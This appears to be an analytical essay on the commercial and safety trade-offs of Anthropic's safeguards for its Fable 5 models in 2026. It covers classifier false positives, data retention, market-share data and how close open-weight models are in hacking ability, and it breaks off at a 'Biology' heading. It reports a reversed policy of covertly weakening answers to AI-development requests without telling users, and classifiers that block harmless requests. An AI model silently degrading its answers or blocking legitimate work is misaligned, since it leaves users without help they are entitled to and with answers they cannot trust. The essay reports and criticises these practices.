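Under ASL-3, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research and the model had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar choice in cybersecurity. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching harmful ones. This "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than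 for any earlier model.

Anthropic accepted these errors partly to avoid delay. In April it had given selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, and general users had been waiting for about two months since then. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that making the safeguards much better before release would have taken weeks or months more. A developer can thus release a model later with precise safeguards or sooner with crude ones, and Anthropic chose the earlier release, which helped most customers but hurt biologists.

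Noqta (2026) reported that the safeguards reacted to a researcher's one-word message, "Hello", and to an immunologist's use of the word "cancer". These cases show that the classifiers could misfire on harmless text, but not how often. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards too strict, according to Silicon Canals.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 because of a government order. Before restoring it on July 1, the company trained a new classifier to stop one reported way around the model's cyber safeguards. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, so the classifier probably added little direct protection.

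Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. In August it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

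The next version brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. This is partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities. It still sends requests for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a client's systems) and exploit writing to Opus models. According to Fable 5.1's system card, its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

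Under that card's definition, a block is a false positive only if the classifier isn't meant to stop that use. So when Anthropic deliberately sends a vaccine researcher to an older model, that doesn't count as a false positive, even though the work is legitimate. The improvements have reduced the number of customers affected, mostly by helping people who occasionally ask about biology or security, but specialists still lose a lot.

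The safeguards deprive specialists of valuable capabilities. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins meant to bind to 12 biological targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field today. Drug companies would presumably pay well for this capability, but they can't get it from the public model. The safeguards can also hurt the public model in comparisons with rivals. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a score of zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

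### A hidden limit on model builders

The original system card for Fable 5 also described a restriction on requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. According to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would make Claude less effective on such requests by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model itself. Users would not be notified or switched to another model. Noqta put the share of affected tasks at roughly 0.05%.

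Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. The limit is unusual among its restrictions because it targets competitors and might benefit Anthropic commercially even if it does nothing for safety.

Critics called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and users can now see when flagged requests go to an Opus model. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

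Notifying people when they trigger the classifier probably makes it somewhat less precise. People determined to evade it can learn from each attempt, so Anthropic has to make the classifier broader to keep it equally hard to evade, and it catches more legitimate work as a result.

But the 0.05% figure leaves out the harm done by secrecy. A user who sees a block knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days acting on it. Anyone doing technical work on AI also had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an honest mistake, so a restriction on about one task in 2,000 could make a much larger group of customers trust the product less.

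### Staff, vetting and stored data

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved employees from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. When it restored the model, it announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A developer with few customers needs much of the same expertise as one with millions, so staff costs are a greater burden for smaller companies, while computation costs grow with use.

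Vetting also takes staff time, and applicants have to spend time on it and give up privacy. Anthropic runs one verification program for security teams and another, developed with the US government, for life scientists. When Fable 5.1 came out, the life sciences program had only just enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organizations. A foreign laboratory therefore couldn't get the unrestricted biology abilities, even for harmless work. Anthropic also offers a discounted plan to academic and nonprofit laboratories once it has verified the lead researcher, but biologists and chemists on that plan still get only Opus models.

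These checks now apply to more than the most powerful models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to the same verification program for advanced cyber abilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Data storage, unlike vetting, affected every business customer. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests and to study false positives. It promised not to train models on the data. A bank or hospital with strict privacy rules had to accept the storage even if nobody there asked about viruses or hacking. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility".

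After customers complained, Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on an alternative in which businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects the businesses' privacy but gives them some of the monitoring work. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. Anthropic has therefore given up some of its ability to detect misuse to make the model more acceptable to businesses.

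## Whether customers switch

Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent months designing an alternative to 30-day data storage unless it feared that the storage would drive away business customers. If such customers do leave, being the only developer to restrict is expensive, and x in the payoff tables is large. There is plenty of market data on who buys from which AI company, but very little on why.

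### What would count as evidence

A safeguard causes customers to switch if, after a developer introduces it, more legitimate spending or usage moves to rivals than price, quality and supply would explain. A drop in market share isn't enough to show this, because developers tend to put their strictest safeguards on their newest and most expensive model, and a customer who turns that model down may be objecting to the price.

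The best test would compare customers affected by a safeguard with similar customers who aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biotechnology firms cut their spending on Claude by 12% after Anthropic adds a biology classifier, while software firms of the same size cut theirs by 5%. Both groups faced the same prices and rival models, so the 7-point difference is a fair estimate of the classifier's effect. Fable 5 would allow this test in both directions, because Anthropic imposed broad biology restrictions in June 2026 and narrowed them in August. If the restrictions had driven biologists away, some should have returned in the autumn.

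It also matters where the lost spending goes. In economics, the diversion ratio is the share of a product's lost sales that goes to a particular rival. In the payoff tables, the rival gains everything the restricted developer loses. In practice, someone who gives up on Fable 5 may do the work by hand or switch to a Claude Opus model, in which case Anthropic keeps the customer.

Estimates of how buyers respond to price would help only indirectly in predicting how they respond to a safeguard. If a 1% price rise reduces use by 2%, a safeguard that makes 1% of answers useless might reduce use by about 2%, since each useful answer costs about 1% more. But a chemist who loses half of their answers pays twice as much for each useful one, and estimates based on ordinary price changes are of little use for predicting how that chemist would react.

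### Leaving, or sending one task elsewhere

When a developer's safeguard blocks some of a business's tasks, the business can cancel its contract, or it can keep the contract and send only the blocked tasks to another supplier. If the business spends $10,000 a month and 2% of its work is blocked, the developer loses $10,000 a month from a cancellation and $200 a month if only the blocked tasks move. Moving only those tasks is also much easier for the business, especially if it already has an account with a rival.

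Many businesses switch AI providers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, publishes monthly figures on what those businesses pay AI companies. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), about 79% of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI, and Anthropic and OpenAI were each losing around 4% of their business customers a month. Ramp concluded that Anthropic wasn't growing by taking customers from OpenAI, since OpenAI's cancellation rate would then have been higher. Still, turnover is high. At 4% a month, a company would lose 39% of its customers within a year if none came back.

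Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that by spring, 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Together with the April adoption figures, this implies that about 23% of all businesses in the sample paid both, up from 16% in January. However, the share of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI had fallen to about two-thirds, so Anthropic was also gaining customers who had no OpenAI account. The article also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, but it does not define switching, and some of those customers may still have been paying the old vendor.

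Okta, whose software lets employees sign in to their work applications, found a similar pattern among more than 20,000 organizations. In June 2026 most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform, and the share using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since May. Okta counts Microsoft 365 and GitHub as AI platforms, which weakens this evidence. A company that writes its documents in Word and its code with Claude could count as having two suppliers.

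Having accounts with several developers makes a firm less likely to leave one altogether and more likely to move individual tasks to another. A safeguard would then mainly reduce spending per customer, which can't be measured by counting customers.

### The Ramp AI Index in 2026

The most widely quoted figures on the rivalry come from Ramp (2026), which measures the share of businesses that made any payment to each AI company in a given month. It uses card, invoice and bank-transfer records from more than 85,000 US firms.

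| Month of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | −4.6 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| May (revised method) | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

The March figures are calculated from the April changes reported in Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Anthropic first appeared to take the lead in April, but that may have been an artifact of how Ramp measured enterprise spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a better method and put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points. If both changes use the new method, OpenAI was still ahead in April by about a point.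 Either way, most of the jump between April and May in the table comes from the change in measurement.

The April figures also give reason not to read too much into any one cause. Claude users were complaining about outages, usage limits and worse answers that month, and Ramp judged that OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost almost nothing. Anthropic's adoption still rose by 3.8 points. If adoption can rise despite these problems, the effect of a classifier that wrongly blocks a small fraction of requests would hardly show up in the figures.

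The sample leans toward technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems, free tools, and the personal accounts that employees use for work. OpenAI looked stronger among bigger companies, at least earlier on. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed large enterprises before Anthropic's 2026 surge and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. It also cited a separate panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both.

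A more serious problem for measuring x is that the index counts a $20 subscription and a $2 million contract equally. Ramp's lead economist estimates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. If Anthropic's own business revenue were equally concentrated and a tenth of the top 1% of its customers left, it would lose 8% of that revenue but only 0.1% of its customers, so the adoption figure would barely change.

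Spending data avoid this problem but are erratic. Ramp also tracks purchases of tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for when customers use their models. Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% in the week ending September 25 to 60.5% in the week ending October 23, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Yet Kharazian found that token spending over all of October grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). Someone could therefore have used these data to argue that customers were leaving either company, depending on the comparison they chose.

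OpenAI may not have lost work even in the weekly comparison. The figures imply that businesses bought about a quarter more tokens from it than four weeks earlier. They spent less because OpenAI's average price per token had dropped by 42%, compared with 16% for Anthropic. That average also falls when customers choose cheaper models, so the drop isn't purely a price cut. Either way, a developer can lose a large share of spending in a month without its customers moving any work to a rival.

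### Why Fable 5 sold slowly

In August several news outlets reported that OpenAI was recovering, but the recovery was in spending growth, not in the number of customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows that Anthropic's lead in adoption widened slightly that month. OpenAI's best month for adoption was September, when it gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 0.2.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that in the month after the heavily safeguarded Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of what they spent. These figures come from a more technical group of firms than those in Ramp's main index, so use of Fable 5 among ordinary businesses was probably even lower.

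Price explains a lot of this pattern, though one would also expect to see it if safeguards drove customers away. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Ramp put its price at about twice that of Sol. Ramp concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance.

Most customers who passed over Fable 5 stayed with Anthropic. In July, customers spent three and a half times as much on Claude Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to Ramp's breakdown of spending by model, reproduced in Willison (2026). Anthropic's overall adoption rose by 1.1 points in the same month. For a customer who finds Fable 5 too expensive or too restrictive, the nearest substitute is another Claude model. Anthropic may earn less from that customer, but it doesn't lose them to a rival.

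One safeguard, a data-retention rule, does appear among the explanations. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Kharazian blamed Fable's weak sales on its cost and its strict data-storage requirements, and credited OpenAI's growth to products that developers liked. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also lists data retention among the causes of Anthropic's slower third quarter. Both are informed opinions, without an estimate of how much business the rule drove away. But they suggest that a measure affecting every business customer did more commercial damage than classifiers that most customers rarely notice.

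A rough calculation supports this. Less than 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's safeguards at launch. If those sessions cost as much as any others and customers took all of them to a rival, Anthropic would have lost less than 5% of its Fable 5 revenue. Fable 5 made up 11.4% of Anthropic's token revenue in Ramp's sample, so the loss would have been under 0.6% of the total. This estimate leaves out customers who cancelled altogether or never tried Fable 5 because of its reputation, and they could easily account for most of the lost revenue.

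### Surveys and model marketplaces

If customers are sending restricted work elsewhere, the shift should show up first where changing models takes seconds, such as on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through a single account. In the week of September 7, 2026, spending there on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, according to *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026).

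A new rival model explains the timing better than safeguards do. Fable 5 had been back on sale for more than two months, and Anthropic had already loosened its biology restrictions in August. A separate chart from Ramp showed OpenAI's new Astra model overtaking Fable in business spending in September. OpenRouter's users also differ from the firms in Ramp's index. Most of OpenRouter's users are developers and individuals, and more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States.

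Firms can also reach open-weight and Chinese models through platforms that host many models, which makes those platforms another likely destination for blocked work. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform in June, up from 4.5% in January. The share rose to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. It grew by about a quarter of a point a month both before and after Fable 5's launch, so the new safeguards caused no visible rush to the alternatives. Of the firms on these platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, which makes them the customers best placed to reroute a blocked task without anyone noticing. Firms on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee a month on AI, compared with $10.59 for the typical paying business.

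Marshall also describes VentureBeat's August survey, which asked 169 organizations with at least 100 employees about the platforms on which they build AI agents. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's platform, 52 (69%) called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) that used Anthropic's. A secondary supplier is easier to drop, so Anthropic may be more likely to lose these customers than its lead in Ramp's index suggests. But 36 organizations were considering adopting Anthropic's platform over the next year, either in addition to their existing one or as a replacement, which is a high number relative to the 45 already using it.

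The survey is a weak guide to switching over time. Respondents chose to take part, and the August group leaned toward mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. The most popular platform changed with the sample: it was Microsoft's in the spring, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. When respondents were asked what worried them about letting a model company control their agents, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, the most common answer, and 16% chose lock-in to one vendor. Businesses that value flexibility this much will probably keep a second supplier whether or not their first one blocks anything.

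### When Fable 5 disappeared

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch. On June 16 Fortune (2026) described the episode as a risk for investors because the government had shown that it would switch off the company's flagship product overnight. Customers went without the model for between two and three weeks, until July 1.

Ramp's data show no sign that many businesses left Anthropic for a rival when they lost access to a model in June, or that they returned afterward. Anthropic's adoption rose by 1.4 points that month, compared with 2.5 in May and 1.1 in July, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1.

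But the index would have missed most of the possible effects. A business that paid Anthropic on June 2 and moved all its work to OpenAI on June 20 still counted as an Anthropic customer for June. Few companies could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for only a few days, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. The suspension therefore shows that businesses don't cancel their accounts in large numbers when they briefly lose the newest model, but it provides little evidence about whether they sent difficult jobs to OpenAI in the meantime.

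The suspension differed in kind from a safeguard. It took Fable 5 away from everyone, including people whose work no classifier would have flagged, whereas a safeguard restricts part of the model for a few people. Customers could also blame the government for the suspension, but when Anthropic itself decides to send a virologist's questions to a weaker model, the virologist has a reason to prefer another company.

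A suspension and a restrictive policy also differ in how long they last. Customers have reason to wait if a model may return next week, but not if the supplier's policy rules out their work for the foreseeable future. Even if few customers switched during the suspension, long-run losses among specialists could therefore be much larger. The response to the suspension could also overstate the losses caused by safeguards. A bank that lost access to Fable 5 may have signed up a second supplier as insurance, and its spending there would look like switching even though the bank had no objection to Anthropic's safeguards. The 1.2-point fall in single-platform companies that Okta recorded for June might partly reflect this, but companies were already moving away from relying on one platform.

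### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, on October 26, 2026. Companies must use an S-1 to warn investors about anything that might seriously hurt the business, and Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks. Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, so a warning isn't evidence that the danger is likely.

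Anthropic lost a customer by refusing to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes. It refused because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. The company warned that other customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

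This is about as direct a link between a restriction and a lost customer as the public record offers, but it is weak evidence about ordinary buyers. The agencies were following a presidential order rather than comparing products and choosing a competitor. A federal district court found in August that the government's actions were retaliation that violated the company's right to free speech, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. An ordinary buyer, such as a drug company that dislikes a biology classifier, can move only its own business to a competitor.

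Mowshowitz says the discussion of pricing and products in Anthropic's S-1 covers the problems that data retention caused for Fable. He reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to keep improving its own AI. If he is right, the company sees falling behind in capability as a much bigger commercial threat than stricter safeguards. He also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, as one would expect from a company trying to reassure investors.

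The same blog post puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames data retention, unpopular Opus models and a strong new competitor. Growth this fast can easily hide the cost of a safeguard. If revenue would have grown by 50% without the safeguards on Fable 5, they cost Anthropic nearly $600 million in three months.

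Losing customers wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to relax its safeguards. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This gives its directors legal discretion to accept a loss, but doesn't reduce the loss.

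### The claim that safety wins customers

The opposing view is that x is negative, because businesses prefer a careful supplier. A company that plans to give an AI agent access to its files has good reason to care whether the developer takes risks seriously. In 2026, the developer best known for its caution grew faster than its main competitor. Adoption of Anthropic in Ramp's original series rose from 19.5% in January to 34.4% in April, including a rise of more than 6 points in March, right after the company's refusal to give way to the Pentagon became national news. Ramp has noted that customers sometimes turn against either company because of its policy positions, so some may have turned toward Anthropic for the same reason.

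But this argument has to meet the same standard as the claim that safeguards drive customers away, and it doesn't. Anthropic's growth began well before the dispute. Okta traces it to the spring of 2025, when Claude Code became popular with programmers. In Ramp's data, Anthropic had already gained nearly 3 points in January, and the later figures imply that it gained about 5 more in February. Claude Code's popularity explains the growth at least as well as a reputation for safety does. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October.

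Some safeguards protect the customer, such as those that keep an agent from deleting a database or leaking confidential documents. A business benefits directly from these and may well pay for them. Others, such as a classifier that stops a stranger from getting help making a virus, protect the public, and buyers have little reason to pay for them.

Fable 5's storage rule protected the public but reduced customers' privacy. A company can therefore gain business through its general reputation for care and still lose some of it because of a particular safeguard against misuse.

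A fair test of the claim would give similar businesses a choice between two versions of the same model at the same price, one with stricter misuse safeguards. Anthropic's sales don't provide this comparison, because Fable 5 differed from the company's other models in both price and ability. Fable 5's slow start therefore doesn't prove that customers dislike safeguards, nor does Anthropic's lead over OpenAI prove the opposite.

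### Which customers have reason to leave

Ramp, Okta, OpenRouter and VentureBeat have published no figures that isolate the effect of safeguards on any group of customers. The conclusions below are inferences from how often each group encounters safeguards and how easily it can switch providers.

Most office workers rarely see a block, and there is little reason to think safeguards affect their choice of supplier. The same is true of customer service departments, whose share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October in Kharazian's data. These departments probably want fast, cheap models, so Anthropic could lose them to cheaper suppliers.

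Software engineers matter most because they spend the most. Fable 5's cyber classifier sometimes interrupted harmless debugging, and engineers can move to a competing tool in an afternoon. Engineering spending on AI has fallen from its summer peak, but that figure combines all suppliers, so it can't show whether spending shifted between them. If false alarms drove away only 2% of engineering spending, the loss would equal more than a tenth of what customer service departments spend. Anthropic's decision to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities suggests that it took engineers' complaints seriously.

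The storage rule gave banks, hospitals and other businesses with strict privacy requirements the clearest reason to refuse Fable 5. Two outside analysts said the problem was real, and Anthropic's change of policy supports them. This evidence doesn't show whether these businesses bought from OpenAI or kept using Opus.

Biologists, chemists and security testers lose the most from safeguards, and some of their work has probably gone elsewhere. Engineering and customer service make up about 85% of classified spending in Ramp's sample, so laboratory scientists must account for less than 15%, although the sample would miss many of the large drug companies. A loss on this scale would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't threaten its business. These specialists can move their blocked work to a rival only if the rival's model is good enough to do it and doesn't block it too.

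## How close the less restricted alternatives are

The marginal-risk argument assumes that people Claude turns away can get the same help from another model, usually an open-weight one. Whether they can depends on the task and may change from month to month.

### Counting the gap in months

Evaluators usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the same test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a general index it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only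 public releases, not models that laboratories have kept private.

How much less an open model can do depends on both its lag in months and how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on a test of the longest tasks a model can finish, measured by the time a person would need. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can finish tasks 1.74 times as long. When a closed model can finish half of all 12-hour tasks, an open one can finish half of all 7-hour tasks. If the length doubled every three months for closed models, the same lag would mean they could finish tasks about 2.8 times as long.

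The measured lag also depends on the test. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models would catch up completely on December 3, 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had held steady at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka put the lag at three months. The research group Epoch AI once estimated the average general lag at three months and later put it at four for 2026.

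Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. A benchmark can't separate two models that both score near the maximum. This happened even with two closed models in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into an attack), but Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used were too easy to show the difference.

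CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same problem. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100 |
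| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |

The first two rows support the claim that rivals offer "similar capability", but the last three count against it and are more relevant to misuse. PortBench is also private, which makes it hard for developers to train on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

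### Hacking ability up to July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest need a specialist with more than ten years' experience.

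At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models for hacking.

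UK AISI concluded from both kinds of test that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark favors something like the second explanation, suggesting that open models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well than closed ones. Clark has a commercial interest in that view, though the longer lag on the longer task fits it.

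CAISI used different tests and also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A cheap run that stalls early is worth less, so a fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. This comparison leaves out every task that was hard for either model.

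Legitimate customers face similar price differences. Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30% of Fable 5's list price. A chemist whose requests Fable 5 blocks may therefore save money by switching, if the cheaper model can do the work.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released between those dates, found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the strongest American models.

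Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench. A model is given one of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and is scored on how far it gets toward a complete attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

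On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The difference in capability is probably larger than the difference in steps, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. An attacker may not need reliability. If K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. However, ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the simulated network has no defenders. On a real network, each failed attempt might set off an alarm.

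K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. The testers turned off system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, on the American models to measure their full abilities, but the public gets versions with these safeguards on. The score of 20 against 0 therefore compares the models' abilities and overstates the difference in what an ordinary user can obtain. If a closed model's classifiers blocked every request for an exploit, K3 would be more useful to an attacker despite being much weaker. An attacker who got past the classifiers would get performance closer to the score of 20.

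The Decoder suggests that safeguards may have helped cause the gap. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. This would explain why K3 did so much better on general tests than on exploits. The explanation is only a hypothesis, and a developer can teach a model to hack in other ways.

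### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored below both on ExploitBench.

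Outside testers confirmed a large improvement. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI had cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Measured by exploits built, GLM-5.3 nearly matched that jump in under five months.

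GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag than Blanco's figures imply, possibly because it uses an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking benchmarks.

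In late 2026, an attacker can download roughly the exploit-building ability that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April. Downloadable models are much further from matching the newest closed models, especially for a long operation. As of October 6, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. This is mildly reassuring, though victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

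### Biology

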